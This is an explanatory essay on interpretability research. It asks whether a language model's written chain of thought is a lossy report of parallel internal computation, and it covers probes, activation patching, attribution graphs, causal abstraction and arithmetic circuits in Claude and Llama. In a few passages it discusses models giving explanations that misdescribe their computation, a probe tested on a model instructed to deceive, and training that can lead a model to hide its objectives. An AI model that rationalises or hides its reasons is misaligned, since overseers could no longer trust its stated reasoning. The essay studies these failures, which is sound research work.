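# Written reasoning as a lossy report of parallel internal computation

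## How a language model computes and writes

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. They can also explain how they reached an answer, but the explanation does not always match the computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. To add 36 and 59, the model works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit along separate internal routes, then combines them. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

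Many models also write out steps before they answer, and it is just as unclear how those steps relate to the model's internal computation. One view is that the steps summarise computation that many components carry out at once, leaving out much of it. A rival view is that the steps are part of the computation, because the model uses them as input as it continues writing. Choosing between these views requires knowing something about how the network processes and generates text, and about the tools researchers use to study its internals.

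### From prompt to next token

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Most current models are transformers, networks made mainly of a stack of layers with the same design. A forward pass is one run through the stack, from the input tokens to a prediction of the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" to study addition. We can follow the last token of that prompt, the equals sign, as an example.

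The network starts by looking up the token's embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that it learned for that token during training. At this point the vector at the equals sign holds nothing about 36 or 59. Each layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its content after layer ℓ as a plain sum (omitting a rescaling step):

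h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of the two parts of each layer. For scale, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position, while GPT-3 has 96 layers.

Attention, the first part of a layer, moves information between positions through several heads. Each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. At the equals sign, the head compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. It then projects the result back to full width and adds it to the residual stream at the equals sign, which can bring in information about 36 and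 59. Where a head reads from and what it copies depend on separate sets of learned parameters.

The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each one, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The entries in the long list are the neurons. Once attention has brought in the two numbers, the MLPs at the equals sign can combine them. Lindsey and colleagues often found that the network fetches information from earlier tokens in the early layers, then does much of the relevant computation at the final position.

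After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The final position is used because only it has access to the whole prompt. The program running the model then picks a token, usually either by taking the most probable one or by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). A small 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied gave "basketball" a probability of 65% as the sport Michael Jordan plays. Taking the most probable token would always produce "basketball", while sampling would produce something else about a third of the time. The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

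### What runs in parallel and what runs in series

The attention heads in a layer run in parallel, and none depends on another's output. This is harder to see in the original 2017 transformer paper, which stacks the outputs of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which turns the product into a sum with one term per head. The neurons of an MLP also run in parallel. Some models, such as GPT-J, run the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel too, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

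The hardware can also process all the positions of a thousand-token prompt in parallel at each layer. This works because the MLP treats each position separately, and attention uses only what the layers below have already produced at the same and earlier positions.

Layers run in series. Layer 20 can use what layer 10 computed, but layer 10 cannot use what layer 20 computes in the same pass. The number of layers thus caps how many steps can depend on one another before the model has to produce a token, and a longer prompt adds positions without adding layers. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call depth the main bottleneck for reasoning that a model does without writing. Written tokens run in series as well, and here the cap loosens, because each new token enters at the bottom of the stack and gets the full set of layers again. (Later positions can also attend to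 internal vectors that the software has cached from earlier ones, so the token is not the only thing that carries over.)

The residual stream has room for several lines of computation at once. An attention head often works with just 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to different parts of the stream without disturbing each other, and what they write stays there until a later layer removes it. A pathway is a chain of components that carries one line of computation towards the output. The space these pathways share is limited. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one. The architecture permits parallel pathways, but only experiments can show whether a model uses them on a given task.

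### Reasoning before the answer and explaining after it

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. Nye and colleagues tested an early version, the scratchpad, in 2021 and found that transformers reasoned better when they wrote out intermediate computation than when they answered directly. Users can get the same behaviour from a general-purpose model by putting worked examples in the prompt, or by adding "Let's think step by step". In *How to think step-by-step* (2024), Dutta, Singh and colleagues used both methods with Meta's Llama-2 7B on puzzles about invented creatures. In one puzzle, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. The model wrote that Max is a lempus, then that Max is a tumpus, and finally that Max is bright. It produced each token of that text in a separate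 forward pass, with all the earlier sentences as part of the input.

In a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks, Pan and colleagues report that writing out steps produced large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. On other tasks the gains were far smaller, and sometimes performance got worse.

Developers now also train models to reason in writing without any special prompt, commonly through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the token choices that led to correct answers more probable. This reward favours text that leads to correct answers, but does not directly favour text that describes the network's internal computation.

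What Claude wrote about 36+59 is an after-the-fact explanation, which is text in which a model describes how it reached an answer it has already given. Because a model can attend only to earlier text, the explanation could not have affected the answer of 95, whereas reasoning written before an answer can affect everything that follows. Dutta and colleagues mention a 2022 finding by Lampinen and colleagues that models did better when prompted for an answer followed by an explanation than when prompted for an answer alone. The model's explanation came too late to have helped, so the gain must have come from something in the prompt.

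Lindsey and colleagues suggest why the model's explanation didn't match its computation in the addition case. Models learn to explain by imitating explanations in their training data, but they learn to add through a different process, so the two may not agree. This argument applies most directly to explanations given afterwards, and we need separate evidence to know whether it also applies to written reasoning.

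### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given quantity from a model's internal activity. They run the model on many inputs for which they know the quantity, record the vector at some layer and position, and fit the probe to predict the quantity from the vector. If the probe does well on new inputs, the vector contains the information, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work largely assumed that models use the information probes find. Given a vector that encodes 36 and 59, a very powerful probe could do the addition itself and output 95 whether or not the model had computed the sum at that point. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

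Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap for a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. They broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept, and removed some of them while the model, instructed to deceive, called statements true or false. One set of features ranked high both in the probe's weights and in their estimated influence on the model's answer. Removing 16 of these flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. The test covered one probe in one model, though the ordering held when the researchers repeated it on fresh data.

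Activation patching is an intervention, a deliberate change to a model's internal activity that directly tests whether the model uses the information there. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activity. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's activity with the saved version, and checks whether the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that component carries information about the landmark. Copying a component's activity from a run with some behaviour into a run without it tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary.

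These two tests can disagree, for example when a model has parallel pathways. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, disrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Real models contain backup heads that behave somewhat like this, although Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that they make up for only about 70% of the loss. Patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country they lead will reveal components that process the person, but miss those that respond only to the need for a country. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a copied value may not fit its new context. It describes strong evidence as a whole pattern of interventions whose effects carry over to new examples.

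Probes and patching work best when the researcher already has a guess to test, and an attribution graph can supply one. The graph is a simplified map of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Single neurons make poor units for such a map because they often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Substituting this network for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, wherever the replacement departs from the original, and freeze the attention weights at their original values. The direct influence of one feature on another is then the activity of the first multiplied by a fixed weight.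 The full map can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it offers only hypotheses about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested theirs by intervening on the original, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as a direct link. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered Sacramento.

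Anthropic's researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even those capture a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The replacement model only approximates the original. The best replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with it on the most likely next token for half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of interventions reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. On some prompts, error nodes, which have no inputs to trace, make up most of the graph.

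Freezing attention leaves another gap, because the graph shows what an attention head copied but not why it read from that position. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the correct option but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have replicated and extended the method. When a graph is used as evidence about parallel computation, a pathway that appears in it and responds to interventions as predicted is probably real. Because of the gaps, a pathway's absence from the graph is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

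## What it means to call written reasoning a lossy report

Suppose a user asks a model whether three 48-seat buses have enough seats for 130 pupils. The model writes, "48 is about 50. Three 50s are 150. That is more than 130, so yes." Very different computations could have produced this text, and how the text relates to the computation depends on which one the network used. Suppose we had a full record of the network's activity, which no researcher has for a real model.

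In the simplest case, the network rounded 48 to 50, tripled it and compared the result with 130, and nothing else affected the answer. The text is then a transcript, meaning its steps match the internal steps one for one and in order.

The text would be a lossy report if a second pathway had run at the same time, divided the pupils among the buses, got about 43 for each, and found that 43 is below 48. Both pathways would have pushed the answer towards "yes", but the text would correctly describe the rounding pathway and omit the other. A reader with only the text couldn't tell whether the network used the rounding pathway alone or both pathways, since either computation could produce the same words.

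Or suppose the prompt opened with several solved problems whose answers were all "yes", and the network repeated the pattern without working out any seats. The text is then a rationalisation: it describes a plausible method that the model did not use. A reader could not notice this, because the arithmetic is correct and the method would have worked.

The remaining term, working state, applies to text that later forward passes read and build on, whether or not it describes what came before. We could test for this by changing 150 to 120 in the text before the model reaches its answer. If the model then answered "no", the later passes were using the number. A text can be working state and also a transcript, a lossy report or a rationalisation. For example, the network might copy its "yes" from the solved problems, and the user might then ask how many seats will be empty. If the model subtracts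 130 from the 150 in its text and answers 20 (the true figure is 14), it has built on a number that played no part in its first answer.

A lossy report omits some causes of the model's answer, but what the reader learns from it is true, and more detail would help. A rationalisation misdescribes the causes, so the reader forms a false belief about why the model answered as it did, and more detail of the same kind would only strengthen that belief.

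Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a common kind of test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. The test plants a hint in the prompt, for example that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. If the model switches to that option and its written reasoning does not mention the professor, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful. They say the reasoning may only be incomplete, because turning a transformer's distributed computation into a linear narrative requires "lossy compression". Which description is right depends on what the hint did. In the bus example, the solved problems might have only strengthened a "yes" that the rounding pathway had already produced, and leaving them out would then be an omission. If the solved problems alone produced the "yes", giving arithmetic as the reason is a misdescription.

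### The argument in five steps

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the main statement of the view that written reasoning is lossy. Their position is that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, although they recommend that people keep using it for communication and monitoring. They had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought, most of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025. About 22% built a method or a safety argument on the text being a true account of the internal computation. (The figure is approximate. When the researchers labelled 100 of the papers themselves, they came within one level of GPT-4o's label, on a five-level scale, 80% of the time.)

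The argument for lossiness can be set out like this:

1. A forward pass computes along many pathways at the same time.
2. Text is a single sequence.
3. So the text can follow at most some of the pathways.
4. The text is about that computation.
5. So the text is a lossy report of it.

Barez and colleagues credit part of this to Dutta and colleagues, saying they argued that written reasoning is at best "a selective and often lossy projection" of internal computation. Neither the phrase nor the argument appears in that paper. Dutta and colleagues found that several attention heads in Llama-2 7B collect the answer to a reasoning step from different parts of the input and write it at the same time. This is evidence for premise 1, but it was Barez and colleagues who inferred a lossy projection from it.

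Premise 1 is empirical and rests on experiments such as those on addition and multi-step reasoning. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with 24 ÷ 3, where different heads might recognise a memorised fact, place the numbers in the 8 times table and carry out the division in parallel. They acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models. Premise 2 follows from how these models produce output, so it needs no experiment.

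Step 3 does not follow from the first two premises alone. A text can describe simultaneous events one after another, as a newspaper does when it reports two battles fought on the same day. The model in the bus example could have added that 130 pupils over three buses is about 43 each, which also fits. Barez and colleagues' claim that a sequential narrative can capture at most one of many simultaneous pathways is therefore too strong. Step 3 also requires a reason why the text could not describe all the pathways in turn, such as a limit on how much information it can carry.

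Premise 4 is also empirical, and it is the premise that the rival view casts doubt on. In their survey, Pan and colleagues conclude that models run several pathways in parallel while writing and also use the text as external memory. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, likewise describe written steps as a record of partial state on which later computation depends. If the text serves mainly as memory, it may not be about the earlier computation in the way premise 4 requires.

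Step 5 needs another empirical premise, that the model really took the steps it wrote down. A lossy report has to be correct as far as it goes, but the existing premises establish only that the text is incomplete. A rationalisation can also be about the computation and incomplete, without being correct.

Barez and colleagues do not consistently assume this, since they call written reasoning a set of "partial rationalisations" soon after introducing the lossy projection. Their list of failures distinguishes lossy reports from rationalisations more clearly. When a model rationalises an answer that a biased prompt gave it, they call the text actively misleading. When a model reaches the answer through an unmentioned shortcut, such as a memorised pattern, they call the text "lossy, not false" and consider it useful once someone has validated it. But they give Claude's explanation of 36+59 as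 an example of a shortcut, when it is a rationalisation by the definitions above. Claude wrote that it had carried the 1, and Anthropic's researchers found that it had reached the sum another way.

### How many bits fit in a token

The usual way to support step 3 is to compare how much information a token can carry with how much the network's internal vectors can hold. Take a model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Choosing one of them conveys at most log₂(128,256) ≈ 16.97 bits, the equivalent of about 17 yes-or-no answers. If the vector at the top of the stack consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it has room for

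4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

The model would need about 3,862 tokens (65,536 ÷ 16.97) to write out everything such a vector could hold, and it computes a new vector for each token it writes. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a vector of 2,560 numbers and gives a ratio of about 2,700 to one.

A token can carry at most seventeen bits, and most tokens carry less. The 18-layer model mentioned earlier gave "basketball" a 65% probability as Michael Jordan's sport. Someone who knew that probability would learn only log₂(1/0.65) ≈ 0.6 bits from seeing the word appear.

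Some of what doesn't fit in the token survives in the cached vectors. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that only layers above the one that produced a cached result can read it, so only the token goes back to the bottom of the stack. They trained one-billion-parameter models that also feed the top vector back in, and these often wrote shorter reasoning. The evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that ordinary models use some of their tokens to carry information forward, which would make those tokens working state.

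The main objection to the calculation is that capacity is not the same as content in use. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) allows for this by counting only a vector's effective coordinates, and only the values of each that the model can tell apart. The capacity of one vector is then

C = d_eff × log₂ B,

where d_eff is the number of effective coordinates and B is the number of distinguishable values. If only 100 of the 4,096 coordinates were effective and each had four distinguishable values, the vector could hold 200 bits, and 12 tokens would be enough to write them out.

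Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can recover from one vector. They froze the model and, for each text, adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, reproduced book passages of up to 1,568 tokens with over 99% accuracy. The model could predict much of that text without the vector, which contributed about 4,866 bits on average. This is around 7% of the vector's theoretical capacity, but as much information as 287 tokens could carry. The researchers optimized these vectors to hold as much text as possible, so a vector that a model produces while working on the bus question may contain far less information relevant to the answer.

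A good summary needs only the variables that mattered, not the whole vector. For the rounding pathway, a couple of dozen tokens were enough to give the rounded seat number, the total, the number of pupils and the result of the comparison. One more sentence would have covered the per-bus pathway. The capacity argument shows only that written reasoning can't be a complete record of the network's activity. To tell whether anything important is missing, we need to know which pathways affected the answer.

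### Which omissions make a text unfaithful

Barez and colleagues accept that a text need not verbalise every internal computation. What they ask for is faithfulness, which is the degree to which a text gives the factors that caused the answer and how they combined. They break it down into four criteria:

- **Causal relevance.** The written steps have to make a difference. If we can replace a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
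- **Causal dependence.** The answer has to come from the written reasoning. Suppose a model correctly works out that a triangle has sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, but the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If the model copies 32 as the perimeter without mentioning the line, its stated steps are not the real reason for its answer.
- **Completeness.** The text has to disclose all the critical causes, so that a reader can use it to understand or predict what the model does.
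- **Soundness.** The reasoning has to meet the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

Barez and colleagues call the four criteria jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not strictly required, because the model may itself reason incorrectly. Nwadike and colleagues avoid this problem by separating faithfulness from validity, which is whether the steps are correct. A lossy report can therefore be accurate about a computation that went wrong. For example, if a model internally multiplies 3 by 48, gets 134 instead of 144, and writes 134, it has given a faithful account of invalid reasoning.

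Completeness is the criterion that matters most for lossiness. Barez and colleagues do not think it requires a one-to-one match with the internal steps, since a text can be informative without one. They want the text to work as an idealised causal model, which leaves out detail but keeps the important causes. Zaman and Srivastava suggest, as a practical standard, that the text should have enough detail for an outside observer to reproduce the model's prediction. They point out that a text could meet this standard without mentioning a hint that influenced the model.

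The bus text meets it, since anyone who follows the steps will arrive at "yes". But suppose each bus has 44 seats. A reader who trusts the text would round 44 to 40, get 120 seats in total and expect the model to answer "no". The per-bus pathway would compare 43 with 44 and favour "yes", which is correct, because the buses have 132 seats in total. If that pathway determines the answer, the reader's prediction fails because the text left the pathway out, even though the same omission did no harm on the original question.

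Barez and colleagues also consider whether it is unreasonable to expect faithfulness from models when people often misreport their own reasons. They answer that human experts work under other checks, such as documents and licensing, and that training can lead a model to hide its objectives, which people are not normally trained to do. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity, so they can compare its written reasoning with its computation. To do this, they need a precise account of when a simple description of a complicated network is true.

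### Causal abstraction

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change inside the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three single-digit numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result at some location, and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, this algorithm stores 3 and outputs 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, it stores 9. If we replace the stored 3 with this 9 while the algorithm is working on 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

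A researcher can then make the same swap in the network by activation patching. They run the network on 4, 5 and 6, save the activity at the location that supposedly stores the sum, and copy it into a run on 1, 2 and 3. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use what is at that location, and 15 would suggest that the location holds the total of all three numbers. If the network's outputs match the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that holds the third number, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which a probe alone could not establish.

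The algorithm can be faithful to the network even if the network has many connections that the algorithm lacks, as long as the algorithm's predictions hold. So a short text can in principle be faithful to a large computation. The match can also be partial, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures it as the proportion of swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

To apply the test to written reasoning, we first have to turn the text into an algorithm with one variable per step. The bus text becomes an algorithm that rounds the seat number, computes a total and compares it with 130. If we change the total from 150 to 120, both in the algorithm and inside the network, the algorithm outputs "no". The network will also answer "no" if it used only the rounding pathway. If the per-bus pathway was also active, the network may still answer "yes", and the text fails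 the test even though the network took every step it describes. Leaving out a pathway that never affects the answer would not cause a mismatch, so a lossy report can be faithful or unfaithful depending on what it omits.

Barez and colleagues also describe a weaker standard, which they call a causal chain of thought. It requires only that the written steps correspond to internal activity that measurably affects later steps and the answer. With both pathways active, the bus text could meet this standard but fail the stricter one.

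In practice, it is hard to find the part of the network that matches each variable, since a model may spread a quantity such as the total over many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the theory to such cases by translating the network's activity into a different set of variables, making the swap there and translating back. The results then depend on which translations the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted translations can map any neural network to any algorithm, so even the rationalisation in the bus example could pass the test. Most researchers rule this out by allowing only linear translations, which assumes that models store information in a linear form.

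## How models add two numbers inside one forward pass

The argument's first premise, that a forward pass computes along many pathways at once, needs evidence from particular tasks. Addition is convenient because a researcher can run a model on every pair of two-digit numbers and knows the right answer to each. Many models write a number such as 95 as a single token, so they have to finish the sum in one forward pass, without writing anything first.

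### Two pathways to 95

Anthropic's researchers used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph starts from features that represent each number's exact value, last digit, or approximate size. These features feed two main pathways.

On the low-precision pathway, features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. On the other pathway, features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers call features that respond to a combination of two inputs "lookup table features" because they work like entries in a memorised addition table.

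Neither result gives the answer alone, but together they do. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five picks out exactly one of them. Here 95 is 3 away from 92, and 85 is 7 away. (A more detailed version of the graph has a third pathway of medium precision, but the principle is the same.)

This method accounts for the carry without a separate step. In the schoolbook method, the tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to 8, and carrying a 1 from 6+9 makes 9. Claude's explanation of its own calculation also described this carry. The low-precision pathway instead estimates the size of the whole sum, so its estimate already includes the extra ten.

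To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They plotted the feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid of a against b, which they called an operand plot. A feature for the last digit of one number appears as evenly spaced stripes, since the other number makes no difference. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 appears as a lattice of dots, at 6+9, 16+9, 6+19 and so on. If it were perfectly selective, it would be active on 200 of the 10,000 prompts, counting both orders. Within this range of problems, the plot describes the feature completely, so the researchers don't have to guess its meaning from a few examples.

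The researchers then tested the pathways in the original model by reversing the sign of chosen features. When they reversed a last-digit feature of either number, activity fell along the whole last-digit pathway, but the feature for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. When they reversed the approximate-size features, the low-precision pathway weakened and the last-digit pathway worked as before. This is good evidence that the pathways run in parallel, because if one had depended on the other, disrupting the earlier one would have disrupted both.

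Reversing the "ends in 6" feature also changed the model's answer, to 98 with high confidence. That number has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6+6, so the researchers caution against reading much into the exact digits.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no addition sign. In a table of astronomical measurements where each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes, it was active where a period had started at minute 6 and the model had to predict the end, minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last digit changed from 5 to 8, as 9 + 9 requires, which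 shows that this feature determines the last digit. Suppressing the feature would have been weaker evidence, because suppressing an important feature could spoil an answer for many reasons.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Researchers can examine individual neurons more directly in Llama 3.1 8B, an open 32-layer model from Meta, than in the replacement model for Claude. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

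Llama represents a number as a set of positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A circle with period T works like a clock face with T hours. The number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers with the same remainder when divided by T share a position. The network stores each position as two coordinates, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, gives 17 as an example in its post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The number 17 sits at position 1 on the circle with period 2, at 2 on period 5, at 7 on period 10 and at 17 on period 100.

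To add two numbers, the model adds their positions on each circle separately. For 6 + 8, the three shortest periods give:

- Period 2: 0 + 0 = 0
- Period 5: 1 + 3 = 4
- Period 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 4

These results fit 14, but they also fit 4, 24, 34 and every other number ending in 4. The longer periods narrow the choice. The sum is at position 14 on the circle of period 20, which rules out 4 and 24 but still allows 34. It is also at position 14 on the circle of period 50, which rules out 34. The next number that fits all the circles is 114.

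The circle of period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position, so most of the other circles would be redundant in exact arithmetic. However, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, compared with 180 degrees on the circle of period 2. Feucht and colleagues follow a 2024 explanation by Zhou and colleagues that the short periods make the result more precise. When they switched off just two neurons that handle the circle of period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Long periods give the approximate size of the answer and short ones give its last digit, which resembles how Claude adds.

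Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. They form one group per period. The neurons in a group fire at regular intervals as the sum increases, and they write to the circle with the same period. Each neuron contributes an arrow on the circle, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points at the right position. The model normally scored 95% on sums of numbers up to 100. It scored 24% with the 28 neurons switched off, and 86% with only those 28 left on in that MLP. Most errors in the last test were on sums of two large numbers, so the researchers suspect they missed some neurons with long periods.

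This is strong evidence for parallel computation. The neurons of an MLP run in parallel, so the period-2 and period-5 groups have to compute their sums independently.

### Changing the month

To test whether the model answers the months question by adding, Feucht and colleagues copied part of its activity into ordinary addition prompts. Activity from "six months after August" made the model answer 14 (6 + 8), regardless of the numbers in the prompt. More than 60% of such swaps gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none gave a month. The extra 100 makes sense because 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles. The researchers suggest that the model never represents the hundreds digit for these questions because the answers don't require it.

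The swaps also worked on questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of these cases, the activity contained the correct sum (30 in this example), so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

In another test, the researchers changed the sum inside the model while it answered questions about months. They used probes trained on ordinary addition to locate the circles and move the sum to a new position. For "What month is four months after March?", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all the prompts, the answers moved to the intended months. Since the probes were trained only on ordinary addition, this supports the idea that the model uses the same circles for both tasks.

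The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the test. They had to make the signal on the circles ten times its natural strength, and even then the results varied from prompt to prompt. The intervention worked for most target months on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". If a signal has to be that strong to change the answer, other activity probably affects the answer too. The researchers also could not work out how the model numbers the days of the week, although switching off the same neurons damaged its answers about them.

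### Heuristics, digits or circles

Researchers also disagree about what the parallel parts are. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues argued that models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues describe this as a small set of neurons that respond to simple patterns, with no coherent algorithm connecting them. One neuron might respond to sums between 200 and 290, and another to sums that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The answer is the number that the active neurons jointly favour. If this view is right, the computation is highly parallel, and a written explanation that sets out a procedure would describe one the model doesn't have.

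Baeumel and colleagues propose that models use a separate circuit for each digit position. In 347 + 231, one set of neurons would handle 7 + 1, another 4 + 3 and another 3 + 2, at the same time. They looked for neurons whose activity distinguished problems by the digits in one column, then swapped their activity between two problems. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the activity of the units neurons from the second problem into the first should change only the last digit of the answer, giving 573.

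In Llama 3 8B, swaps between addition problems produced exactly the predicted number 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for the 70B version were lower, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. In the units test on the 8B model, the probability of the original answer fell by about 79 percentage points. The predicted answer gained 31 of those points, other combinations of digits from the two answers gained 18, and numbers that were not combinations of the two answers gained the remaining 30.

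The swaps mostly favour the right digit, but they also disrupt other things, perhaps because the circuits are so large. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer counted as part of one of them, whereas Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons. The result supports parallel processing of the digits, but it doesn't isolate the pathways as cleanly.

The main experiments also excluded problems with a carry, on which the accounts differ most. If a model adds each column separately, the tens column of 36 + 59 gives 8, and another mechanism has to raise it to 9. If the model estimates the size of the whole sum, as Claude does, no correction is necessary. In a smaller test, Baeumel and colleagues copied the activity of the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. Probability moved mainly to 572, which has the new last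 digit but no carry, and much less to 582, which has both. The units circuit therefore supplies its digit without the carry, which must come from somewhere else in the network.

The three accounts partly overlap. A number's position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 depends only on its last digit, so a method that sorts neurons by digit position would probably put neurons for these circles in the units circuit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are also fragments of digit circuits. In a small qualitative study, which they call preliminary, they found a neuron for even sums in the units circuit and one for sums from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. Circles do not explain everything, since Anthropic's researchers also found features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and such numbers do not recur at regular intervals.

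The number of these pathways that run in one forward pass also depends on what the model has to write next. Gemma 2 9B writes numbers one digit at a time. When it was about to write the first digit of a three-digit sum, Baeumel and colleagues found a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that shrank after a few layers, and no units circuit. The model could compute the units digit in a later forward pass.

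### Carries as a matter of degree

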